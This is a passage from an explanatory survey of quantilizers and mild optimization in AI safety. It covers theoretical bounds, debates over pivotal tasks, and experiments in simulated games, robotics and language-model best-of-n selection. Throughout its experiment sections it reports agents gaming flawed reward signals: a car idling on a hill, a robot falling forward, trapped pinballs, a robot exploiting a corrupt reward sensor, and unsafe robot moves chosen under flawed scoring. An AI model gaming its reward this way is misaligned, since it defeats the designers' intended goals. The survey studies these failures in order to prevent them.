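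In the game, the cost bound limits the chance of murder at ten bricks to about one in 10 trillion, and the true chance is far lower. From 31 bricks onward, the bound exceeds 1, so it rules out nothing, although murder remains unlikely until the tower has more than 60 bricks. An agent that stopped at 20 bits of selection would be very safe but would almost never complete a tower of 75 bricks.

Kwa presents the model as mostly a curiosity, because it leaves out human oversight, the shape of the AI's goals and the way training favours some plans over others. The model also assumes a base distribution that is very bad at the task. If γ imitated a skilled builder who placed a normal brick 99% of the time and a wobbly one nearly all the rest, 47% of ordinary attempts at 75 bricks would succeed. The quantilizer would then need about one bit, and if p were still 10⁻²⁰, the chance of murder would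 be about one in 10¹⁸. Murder would become more likely than success only at about 4,100 bricks, a height the builder would reach once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

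## Arguments from the tasks a quantilizer would have to do

The brick tower was hard for an agent that imitated random placement and easy for one that imitated a skilled builder. So whether a quantilizer is too weak depends on the task and the people it imitates. Much of the argument has been about an extremely hard task, protecting humanity from other AI systems.

### Could an organization use a quantilizer to "win"?

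When Taylor set out the design in 2015, she left for later research the question of whether an organization with a superintelligent AI could use something like a quantilizer to "win", meaning to reduce existential risk drastically, for example by shutting down rogue AI projects. She suggested working out what capabilities this would require, to see whether a cautious agent would have them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, sets a very high standard for what the AI must do. In *AGI Ruin*, he asks for an AI that carries out "some pivotal superhuman engineering task", though not for perfect goals or certainty that nobody dies. He has argued elsewhere that once many groups can build dangerous AI, somebody must stop all of them from destroying the world within months or a couple of years. He reasons that if people could do this without superhuman help, they could do it now, and he knows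 of no act that would achieve it.

A quantilizer is badly suited to a demand like this. Let s be the chance that a plan drawn from γ succeeds, and r the chance that it causes a catastrophe. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as γ to choose any given plan, so it succeeds with probability at most s/q and causes a catastrophe with probability at most r/q. An even chance of success therefore requires q to be no larger than 2s, which makes the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe at least r/(2s). The table assumes that r is one in a billion.

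| Chance that an ordinary plan succeeds | Largest q that allows an even chance of success | Ceiling on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 1 in 200 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 20 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a trillion | 2 in a trillion | No limit |

Lowering q raises the upper limits on the chances of success and catastrophe by the same factor, so the guarantee is useful only on tasks where ordinary plans succeed much more often than they cause a catastrophe. An organization would do a decisive task only once, so it might accept a 1% risk that would be absurd for a system making thousands of decisions a day. Even then, experts would have to come up with a winning plan about once in 20 million tries.

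Yudkowsky's Arbital entry on mild optimization explains the weakness using the imaginary opponent, who can assign enormous harm to any outcome that is currently very improbable. A quantilizer therefore avoids narrowing the future too much, even toward outcomes of very high utility. Yudkowsky suspects that measures of low impact have a similar problem, since they may count a good long-run future as a large impact.

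A defender can reply that a 20-bit allowance lets a quantilizer do roughly what a million expert teams could do if each wrote a plan and someone picked one of the best. Yudkowsky's claim that people can't do the job is about the few teams that exist. But the score would have to be accurate enough to identify a winning plan before anyone tried it. If failed attempts did little harm and were easy to spot, people could keep trying, and the quantilizer would only save them time.

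Large tasks also involve building other machines, and MIRI's writers disagree about what a quantilizer would do then. According to Arbital, the key idea in quantilizing is that the agent is not indifferent between building a powerful optimizer and doing the work itself. MIRI made the narrower claim that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so is bizarre under γ. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds new agents.

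How well this protection works depends largely on whose behaviour γ describes, because AI researchers build optimizers far more often than bakers do. If 1% of the plans in γ hand the job to a maximizer, and those plans score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will always choose one of them. An organization that wanted to shut down rogue AI projects would probably base its γ on the behaviour of AI researchers, so the protection would be weakest on the task Taylor asked about.

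Abram Demski, one of the survey's authors, worked for some time on more elaborate agents built from quantilizers. By December 2020, in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, he was beginning to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong place to start.

### Harms and benefits that cancel

A task that an ordinary person could easily do can still be a bad choice for a quantilizer. One of Carey's four conditions for using a quantilizer is that the quantilizer must not make rare, enormous, unseen benefits any rarer. This condition is closely related to Taylor's worry about "butterfly effects".

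Sending an email now instead of in five minutes might change who meets whom, which might have huge consequences a century later. Taylor suggested that most ordinary actions could be very good or very bad in this way, and that a superintelligence could predict which. People can't predict this, so the harms and benefits of their actions roughly cancel, but selecting among actions can upset that balance.

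Suppose γ covers 10,000 equally likely emails, half with a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half with a hidden harm of 1,000. The agent keeps the top tenth by score. If the score is unrelated to the hidden effects, about half of the emails it keeps are harmful, and the average hidden effect is near zero. If 55% of them are harmful, the average hidden effect is a loss of 100 per email, while the emails might differ by only a few points in the score the designers can compute.

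An assistant scored on the replies it gets this week has no obvious reason to favour the harmful half. But if the score depends on the state of the world in a hundred years, and the agent can foresee the effects, it will choose actions directly based on them, and a flaw in the score could easily make it favour the harmful half. The problem is therefore probably small for an email assistant and serious for an agent that is supposed to secure humanity's future. Taylor left open how much it matters in practice. She asked whether "false thermodynamic miracles", a way of making an AI plan as if some extremely improbable physical event had happened, could interfere with these effects.

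A quantilizer can do worse than imitation by missing accidental benefits, even if its plans cause no hidden harm. Suppose one research plan in 1,000 leads by accident to a discovery worth 10,000 points, which adds 10 points to the value of an average plan. Plans are scored on finishing on schedule, and the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. Choosing from the top tenth gains about 3.5 points. But if the accidental discoveries come only from untidy plans that run late, the quantilizer never makes one, so it loses the 10 points and ends up 6.5 points worse than imitation.

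### Tasks where good enough is enough

Much useful work has a natural stopping point, such as Arbital's example of painting one car pink. Once a plan paints the car reliably, improving it further adds almost nothing, so a quantilizer loses little on such tasks, provided people already do them fairly often.

The Arbital entry recommends combining mild optimization with a small, achievable goal and a penalty on impact. An agent penalized for side effects may try so hard to drive them to zero that it breaks a measure with even a subtle flaw. A mild optimizer puts less pressure on the measure, but an agent that is only mild might find a lazy plan that still fills the galaxies with pink cars. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) likewise surveys eight research areas, aimed both at choosing better objectives and at preventing harm when the objective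 is slightly wrong.

A quantilizer's score can include the impact penalty. If the penalty overlooks some kind of damage, the cost bound still limits how often the quantilizer causes it, relative to how often people do. A maximizer with the same penalty has no such limit.

### Imitating better or faster people

Designers can also make success at a task more probable by changing γ. If novices solve a problem once in 10,000 attempts and experts once in ten, replacing novices with experts in γ gains about ten bits without using any of the allowance. The designers still need to check that the experts are as safe as the novices, because an expert chemist's occasional bad plan may be much worse than a student's.

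A very accurate model of one expert creates a different difficulty, because it might predict what that person would do with near certainty and leave the quantilizer almost nothing to select from. If γ gives one plan a probability of 0.99 and every other plan scores higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 still follows the usual plan 90% of the time. One suggestion in the early discussions was for the expert to randomize deliberately, though it isn't clear how. Another was to weight actions by how little impact they have instead of by how often people take them. Pooling many experts seems simpler, since they already disagree.

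Speed is another way to get more from human-like plans. Carey took some comfort that pure imitation is safe in theory even when hidden harms and benefits have no limit, and pointed to brain emulation and to methods that split a problem into small pieces of human reasoning. The drawback, Carey thought, is that such systems basically make thinking faster rather than better. That would be enough for a task that a good team could finish in 50 years but has to finish in one, though not for a task that needs an idea no amount of ordinary work would ever produce.

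### Targeted impact

Designers might also use Taylor's targeted-impact version, which limits the agent only in a chosen domain. MIRI's announcement says this may bring a larger share of maximization's benefits than of its drawbacks. In the 100-step game the domain was ten risky steps, but it could be one channel through which the agent affects the world.

Suppose an agent designs computer chips, and its developers believe it could cause serious harm only through its use of the network. Of the engineers' plans that make up γ, 90% don't use the network, 9% make routine searches, and 1% do something stranger. The developers limit only the network behaviour, allowing each kind at most twice as often as it occurs in γ. The agent can then combine each kind with the best chip design it can find. If chip quality follows a bell curve, the best of a billion designs is about 6 standard deviations above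 the mean, while an ordinary quantilizer with q = 0.5 averages 0.8 above it. Strange network behaviour still occurs at most 2% of the time.

An agent like this could achieve an engineering feat that no person would, but the guarantee doesn't cover the chip itself. If some chips have a dangerous flaw that raises their score, the agent will choose one of them, so the designers need another reason to trust the chip, such as thorough testing.

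It isn't clear that Taylor's version works this way. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn doubts it because the condition at the end of her section on targeted impact is, he reports, exactly the one she gives for ordinary quantilizers. None of the comments resolved his doubt. If the cap still applies to every complete plan, he is right that the algorithm stays the same, and the agent never gets to pick the best of a billion chips.

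The designers could still gain something, because they would count only harm in the domain. That makes k smaller and justifies a smaller q. On the earlier task with evenly spread scores, reducing k from 0.005 to 0.00005 lowers the best q from 0.1 to 0.01 and raises the guarantee from 0.90 to 0.99. However, the agent still can't reach a plan that people would almost never make.

### Aiming at a set value

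Aspiration-based agents don't use a base distribution. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes a method that lets designers specify a range of acceptable results, called an aspiration set, for several quantities at once. In one example, the agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any mixture, for at most one euro each. The agent succeeds if the expected totals fall inside the set. It gains nothing by buying more fruit, and the designers don't have to decide how many euros an orange is worth.

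The method needs a complete model of a finite task in which the agent never returns to an earlier state. It first finds a few reference policies whose expected totals form the corners of a simple shape, such as a triangle when there are two quantities. Any target set that overlaps this shape is achievable. At each step the agent considers several actions, gives each its own target set, and chooses among them with probabilities that keep the expected total in the current target set. After observing the next state, it sets a new target set and repeats the process. The amount of preparation grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states.

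Many policies usually meet the same target, and the agent uses safety criteria to choose among them. One of the designers has argued in discussion that an agent should select plans by explicit criteria like these rather than by plain randomization. Dima and colleagues also consider the goals of quantilizers too restricted for many applications, because those goals depend on a single number.

These agents escape the charge of weakness in one respect, because they achieve any achievable target, even one no person has ever achieved. But they give up the cost bound. In the trading example, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 has an expected score of 8 and an expected true utility of 6.4, and the result would be the same if any other plan it kept carried the harm of 8 instead. An aspiration-based agent told to score 8 on average could always choose the plan that scores 8, for a true utility of 8. It could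 also choose the harmful plan seven times in nine and the worst plan otherwise, for the same expected score but an expected true utility of about 1.8. The safety criteria have to prevent the second choice, and Dima and colleagues describe them as heuristic.

The two approaches could still work together. Dima and colleagues point out that a system with a large goal may divide it into subtasks, each with its own aspiration set. A quantilizer could do the subtasks that people complete fairly often, and the hard part would be dividing up the goal.

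### A ward rota and a worldwide shutdown

A quantilizer is well suited to drawing up the weekly rota for a hospital ward. Suppose experienced managers cover every shift in 20% of their drafts, and the score is the number of shifts covered. With q = 0.2, the agent covers every shift every time, as a maximizer would. The score leaves out many requirements, such as that a particular nurse shouldn't work three nights in a row, but managers mostly respect these without writing them down. If one in 10,000 of the managers' drafts contains a dangerous mistake, at most one in 2,000 of the agent's rotas will. Over a year, the agent would make at most 0.026 dangerous mistakes on average, compared with about 0.005 for the managers. The ward needs nothing better than a full rota, and rotas are unlikely to have enormous hidden benefits that the agent could lose.

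A quantilizer is not suited to shutting down every rogue AI project in the world. Suppose a plan from a capable government team would work once in a trillion times and start a major war once in a billion. With q at one in a million, the quantilizer would succeed at most once in a million times, but it could start a war as often as once in 1,000. If plans are scored by how few projects are still running, some that start a war may rank near the top, because bombing data centres also stops projects. Nobody has done this task before, so the quantilizer would have no demonstrations from which to learn what the score leaves out.

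Some parts of the job look more like the rota. For example, inspectors might need to find out whether a data centre's electricity use matches the work its owner has declared. If experts get such a case right one time in four, and a second team can check the answer, two bits of selection are enough.

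## Experiments in small simulated environments

The ward rota and trading program examples are calculations that assume an agent can rank every plan and sample exactly from the best ones. A real system has to learn from limited data. A few researchers have built quantilizers, or agents much like them, and run them in simple simulations. The researchers define the true reward themselves, so they can measure what an agent gains over imitation and what it loses by relying on a flawed score.

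### When some states report a false reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is false in some states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. Everitt and colleagues proved that no agent can do much about this problem if any reading might be false, since every agent's worst-case loss is then at least half as large as the worst agent's.

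They therefore assume that at most m of the N states are corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, and that good states are common. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and for any δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ, so at least half the states are worth 0.5 or more. Even under these favorable assumptions, an agent that seeks the highest reading can settle in a corrupt state and miss almost all the available true reward. An agent that treats readings only as evidence about the true reward can fail in the same way, because it too ends up preferring one particular reading.

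Their quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with a reading of at least δ, and stays there. At least (1 − δ)N states pass this test and at most m of them are corrupt, so the agent's average true reward is at least

δ·(1 − m/((1 − δ)N)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N), which guarantees an average reward of at least (1 − √(m/N))² per step. If one of 100 states is corrupt, the threshold is 0.9 and at least ten states meet it. The agent picks an uncorrupted state at least nine times in ten and earns at least 0.9 there, so it averages at least 0.81. Its *regret*, the shortfall from an agent that knows the true rewards, is at most 0.19 per step. With one corrupt state in 1,000, regret is at most about 0.06.

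This is close to what Taylor's method gives. A uniform choice of state corresponds to γ, and k is at most 0.01. If scores are evenly spread, Taylor's formula gives a lower bound of 0.86. The bound of 0.81 is lower because Everitt and colleagues treat every sound state that passes the threshold as if it scored exactly the threshold.

The result also depends on sampling among states instead of actions. Suppose one action leads to a sound state worth nearly 1, and a thousand other actions all lead to a single corrupt state with a reading of 1. An agent that randomizes over states ends up in the corrupt state half the time, while one that randomizes over actions almost always ends up there. A quantilizer over equally likely actions would fail too, because its top-ranked actions all lead to the corrupt state.

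On most tasks, an agent can't earn much by staying in one state. Sampling among high-scoring policies isn't a reliable alternative, because many of them may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues' general agent therefore samples among policies that earn their reward in separate sets of states. Its guarantee can be much weaker, because an agent that has to travel spends little time in each rewarding state. Everitt and colleagues also call the design unsuitable for practical use because it needs so much data and computation. They are more hopeful about quantilizing in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where driving in circles scored only about 20% more than winning. A quantilizer could probably choose among many winning routes there by giving up about 20% of the score.

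### A grid with one false tile

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile has a reading of 1 but is worth nothing. The grid also has one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles are worth 0.1. They compared the agent with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action and usually takes the best, and with a softmax version that favours better actions less sharply. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. The last two rows are calculated from the tile values.

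| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Staying on a random tile | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Staying on a random tile that passes | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

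With four goal tiles, the quantilizing agents earned at least three times as much as an agent that stays on a random tile, the equivalent of imitation here. Their observed reward was about as high as Q-learning's, so the randomness barely reduced it, even though observed reward is the flawed measure. These averages cover widely varying results, since an agent that settles on one tile earns either about 0.9 or about nothing.

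The results with one goal tile are harder to explain. All three thresholds exclude the empty tiles and admit the goal and the false tile, so in theory the agent should earn 0.45 with any of them. At 0.5 and 0.8 it earned far less, probably because of how it learned rather than the selection rule. For one corrupt state in 25, the theorem's recommended threshold is 0.8, which would guarantee 0.64, but that guarantee doesn't apply to this grid, where most tiles are worth only 0.1. The recommended threshold did worst of the three with one or two goal tiles and best with four.

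### Three games with the wrong score

Carey tested quantilizers that learn from human players, which is closer to Taylor's proposal. He gave the agents a deliberately wrong score in each of three standard test environments.

| Game | Score given to the agent | True reward | Human games | Games left at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (a car in a valley must reach a finish line on the right) | How far right the car is | Minus one for every time step | 901 | 9 |
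| Hopper (a one-legged robot must move forward) | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance travelled | 3,835 | 38 |
| Video Pinball (an Atari game) | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for time the ball spends between two bumpers | 380 | About 4 |

For each quantilizer, Carey used *behavioural cloning*, training a neural network to predict the players' actions in the top-scoring fraction q of the human games. He trained the imitator the same way, but on all the human games. The optimizers were standard reinforcement-learning programs trained on the wrong score: SARSA for Mountain Car, PPO for Hopper and Rainbow for Video Pinball. Carey chose SARSA because it did well when he gave it the true reward, so it is fair to blame its failure on the wrong score.

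All three optimizers exploited the score. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball program trapped the ball between the bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the optimizers in every game. We can infer little from this about whether quantilizers are weak, because Carey had picked scores that an optimizer could exploit, and in pinball the size of the optimizer's loss depends on the penalty the experimenter sets.

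Imitation is the more useful comparison, and the results against it were mixed. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks, which is true of the optimizers but not of imitation. His description of the method gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but he plots results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, so the only clear success used a value outside the described range. Each result is also based on only five training runs.

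### Why the guarantee and the results disagree

The quantilizer did best in Hopper, though Video Pinball should have been the best case for quantilizing. In Video Pinball, the penalty can only lower the true reward, so the hidden cost is never negative and the cost bound applies. In Hopper and the remaining game, the true reward can exceed the score by any amount, and Carey's theory gives a guarantee only for imitation.

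Part of the explanation is that the cost bound doesn't guarantee that the selected games will be better than the rest. In Hopper they were better, because people who leaned further forward also tended to travel further. The Mountain Car score is less helpful, because a player who lingers on the right-hand slope can score well while losing a point of true reward at every step. The ranking may therefore favour slow games.

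The quantilizers were also only approximate. Carey points out that he had a sample of human games, not the full base distribution, and that the trained network only roughly reproduces the games it learns from. Both problems get worse as q falls. In pinball, keeping the top 1% leaves about four games to train a deep network that plays from screen images. A network with so few examples will often meet situations that none of them covers. The agent's score rose as q fell in Mountain Car and Hopper, but showed no clear trend in pinball. Because selecting for score didn't reliably improve even the score, the pinball result was mainly a failure of learning rather than performance given up for safety.

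The Hopper agent also departed from the theory by averaging the movements that its networks predicted for each joint, instead of drawing an action at random. If half the selected players push a joint forward and half push it back, the average holds it still, which none of them did. Averaging can therefore break the cap of γ(a)/q on each action's probability, so the cost bound wouldn't cover the agent even with a well-behaved score.

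Better data and larger networks might therefore make a quantilizer stronger than these experiments suggest. But the experiments give little reason to expect large gains over the people it copies. Even in Hopper, which had the most data and a score that tracked the goal, the quantilizer clearly beat imitation only when it kept just one game in 100. The experiments also can't show how a very capable agent would perform, because the Mountain Car and Hopper networks had two layers of 20 units each, and their demonstrations came from Carey and a student volunteer playing with a keyboard.

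The best setting also varied from task to task, and the experimenters could identify it only because they knew the true reward. *MONA* (2025), a paper on stopping agents from gaming a reward over several steps, lists quantilization among the alternatives to its own method but notes that designers find it hard to assess what counts as "good enough".

### Aiming for a set return

Aspiration-based agents, which aim for a target value instead of the highest one, have run into a different difficulty. *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023) modifies Q-learning so that the agent aims for a chosen average return. If no action's estimated value matches the target, the agent chooses randomly between two actions, one valued above the target and one below, with probabilities that make the average estimated value equal the target.

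*aspiration based q learning*, a write-up of the project, reports that the method showed promise in bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly picks from a set of options and its choice doesn't affect what comes next. It fell short in a simple boat race and on an empty grid. One version of the agent aims for a fixed point between the worst and best action at every step. In one small example, aiming halfway earns a quarter of the possible return rather than half, because the agent has to make two good choices in a row to earn anything.

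Another version sets a target for the whole task and subtracts each reward as it arrives. Suppose the target is 10 and the agent earns 15 on its first move. The remaining target is now −5, and if no remaining action can lose points, the agent overshoots. Dumas tried rescaling the target after each step to keep it achievable, but this requires accurate estimates of the best and worst returns still available. Early in training the estimates were too low, so the agent acted as if it had to maximize to reach its target.

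An ordinary maximizer only has to identify the best action, so its estimates can all be wrong by a factor of two without changing its choice. An agent with a numerical target can't tolerate that error. A quantilizer could, since it only has to rank plans correctly around the cut-off. Dumas didn't test quantilizers, but the project suggests that they have a practical advantage over agents with numerical targets, which can in principle reach any achievable target.

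### Selecting a robot's next move

A more recent simulation, in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses a much stronger base policy, a trained model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. At each decision, the model proposes up to 75 short movements, a simulator predicts and scores the result of each, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. This method, best-of-n, is subject to the same cap on each choice as a quantilizer with q = 1/75.

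Khattar and colleagues put deliberate errors into the scoring simulator and ran 60 tasks ten times each. They counted how often the robot finished without breaking a safety rule, for example by touching a nearby human hand. They also tried a softer selection rule that favours high-scoring movements without always taking the top one. In the last column of the table, the strength of selection differs for each error.

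| Error in the scoring simulator | No selection | Best of 75 | Softer selection among 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 43.8% | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 43.8% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Object positions off by about 10 cm | 43.8% | 44.5% | 45.8% |

With an accurate simulator, best-of-75 reached 49.8%, so selection with a flawed score kept about half of the available gain on average. The softer rule did better than always taking the top score, but this advantage is uncertain because differences of about 4 points are only one and a half times the standard error, if the runs are independent. The improvement of 8 or 9 points over no selection, in the first two rows, is much more certain, though very soft selection lost most of it.

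On some tasks, selecting from more proposals made the robot much less successful. When it had to hand over a can of soda and the object positions were wrong, it succeeded in five of ten attempts with five proposals per decision, but in only one of ten with 75.

Khattar and colleagues also counted the decisions in which the robot would choose a movement that looked safe to the simulator but wasn't. With wrong object positions, the number rose from 95 with five proposals to 161 with 75 proposals. The cost bound rises fifteenfold over that range, so actual hidden harm grew far more slowly than the bound allows. That comparison covers single decisions, but a run can include up to 40, and the factors multiply across decisions, so the bound guarantees nothing for a whole run.

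## Experiments with language models

Researchers have tested selection among a model's own proposals on language models as well as robots. A language model is a convenient base distribution because each run draws a new sample, and a computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming. The results show how much ability limited selection adds, and how strongly developers can select with a flawed score before the answers get worse.

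### How close best-of-n comes to a quantilizer

Most of these experiments use best-of-n, which has the same cap on each answer's probability as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. To compare the two more closely, rank all the answers the model might give by score, and let u be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n of them do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Taking the derivative shows that best-of-n makes an answer at percentile u

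n·uⁿ⁻¹

times as likely as the model itself does. This factor gets close to n only for answers near the very top, while the quantilizer makes every answer it keeps n times as likely.

| | Best of 10 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Best of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average percentile | 0.909 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance of an answer from outside the top tenth | 35% | 0% | 14% |
| Most that any answer's probability can grow | 10 times | 10 times | 19 times |

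Best-of-n needs a cap nearly twice as loose as a quantilizer's to reach the same average percentile. Experiments with best-of-n therefore slightly understate the scores a quantilizer would get under the same cap.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) analyse a variant of best-of-n that very closely approximates a quantilizer, though they don't use the word. It draws N answers and returns a random one from the best N/M. With N = 100 and M = 10, it picks from the best ten answers, so no answer becomes more than ten times as likely, and the average percentile is 0.946. Drawing 1,000 answers and picking from the best 100 raises the average to almost exactly 0.95 and keeps the cap at ten. With ordinary best-of-n, every extra draw raises the cap, so developers can't use more computation without also selecting more strongly.

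Sriraman and Block's paper is purely theoretical, and none of the experiments below runs a quantilizer. Best-of-n comes closest because, like a quantilizer, it caps how much more likely any of the model's answers can become. Power sampling and reinforcement learning also make some answers more likely and others less likely, but without a fixed cap.

### What selection adds when a computer can check the answer

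Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and measured *coverage*, the fraction of problems that at least one attempt solved. Coverage is the success rate that best-of-n would have with a perfect check.

| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts | Number of attempts | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
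| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, faults in real software (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% | 250 | 8 |
| Gemma-2B, competitive programming (CodeContests) | 0.02% | 7.1% | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| Pythia-160M, competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% | 10,000 | 13.3 |

Choosing the best of 250 attempts, which is about eight bits of selection, more than tripled the number of software faults the first model fixed. The best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt. A quantilizer with the same cap would do at least as well as choosing the best of 250. If one attempt in 250 succeeds, the best of 250 attempts succeeds 63% of the time, while a quantilizer with q = 1/250 always succeeds.

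These results count against the complaint that a few bits of optimization add little, at least for tasks that either succeed or fail and that the model sometimes completes. That last condition does not always hold, since none of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts.

Selection was also sometimes cheaper than using a better model. At 2024 prices and with the same supporting software, five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the faults for a total of $10.80, while a single attempt by GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39 and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. The advantage depended on the task. With the same amount of computation, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had higher coverage than the 70-billion version on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger model almost always did better on CodeContests. Jermyn's advice to spend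 on a better model therefore doesn't hold for every task.

The gains were much smaller when no computer could check the answers. On MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the 8-billion-parameter model's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% to 98.4%. (Coverage may overstate the model's ability here, because a wrong argument can end in the right number.) Brown and colleagues then picked one final answer to each problem, either by majority vote or with a *reward model*, a network trained to score answers. Even with the method that gained more, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. On this task, better scoring would have helped far more than a looser cap.

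### Whether training goes beyond what selection can find

Developers often improve a model's reasoning through *reinforcement learning*, which makes answers more likely when they earn a reward, for example for being correct. If this training only makes the model produce its occasional good answers more often, selecting from the original model's answers could achieve much the same result. But if it teaches the model new abilities, a quantilizer based on the original model would lack them.

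*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports the first view. It reports that the base models could already produce the reasoning found in the trained models' answers, and that training often reduced the range of problems a model could solve. Six popular training methods performed about equally well, and all fell far short of what was possible using the base model's own answers. However, training a model on a stronger model's answers could add new patterns of reasoning.

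Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to match reinforcement learning without any training. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales the results to add up to 1. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Doing this exactly would require the probability of every possible answer, so the program approximates it. It repeatedly rewrites an answer from a random point onward and tends to keep the more probable version. This takes about nine times as many tokens as writing one answer.

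The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Karan and Du also tested low-temperature sampling, a standard setting that sharpens the probabilities of each token separately. The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

| Model and task | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
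| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the Qwen model, power sampling achieved 87% of the gain from training in mathematics and did slightly better than training in programming. The Phi results are less informative because training barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. Low temperature alone accounted for about three-quarters of power sampling's gain on the Qwen mathematics problems. The rest came from sharpening whole answers instead of single tokens. Similarly, a quantilizer on long tasks does better by selecting among whole plans than by selecting at each step.

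Power sampling has no separate score, so designers can't use it to pursue a goal of their choice. It also lacks the quantilizer's limit on how much more likely any answer can become. If every token in a 679-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³¹, and power sampling could make it many trillions of times as likely.

Later results are mixed. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up to Karan and Du's work that shares its main title, cites growing evidence that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates a model on reasoning it could already produce. But *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that power sampling gained little on harder problems when tested with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. On the 30 problems from 2025, the model solved 13.8% with power sampling and 13.3% when it always wrote its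 most likely next token. On 90 problems from earlier years, the figures were 10.0% and 11.1%. Power sampling also raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* describes training's contribution as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with the 2025 paper even in its title, which ends with "Beyond the Base Model".

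How often a base model produces a piece of reasoning matters more to a quantilizer than whether it can produce it at all. Suppose training changes five decisions in a long solution, and the base model would make each of them correctly one time in 100. The base model can produce the solution, but finding it takes about 33 bits of selection. If the model makes each decision correctly half the time, five bits are enough. Comparisons in which the base model catches up with the trained model after a few hundred attempts therefore suggest that a quantilizer could recover most of the gain from training, provided that it can recognize a correct answer.

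### Where more selection starts to hurt

Selecting harder on an imperfect score can make answers worse. Huang and colleagues also tested best-of-n in experiments, using four reward models of different sizes to score answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy, compared with taking a single answer, from choosing the best of 8,192 answers (13 bits) or from using a chi-squared penalty on departures from the base model.

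| Reward model (parameters) | School mathematics: best of 8,192 | School mathematics: chi-squared penalty | Competition mathematics: best of 8,192 | Competition mathematics: chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

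On the school mathematics problems, 13 bits of selection made answers worse with the weakest reward model and clearly better with the two strongest. This fits the idea of selecting harder when the score is more reliable. But reliability varied by task, so designers would have to measure reliability for each kind of task. The largest reward model did best on the school problems but only about half as well as the Llama model on competition problems.

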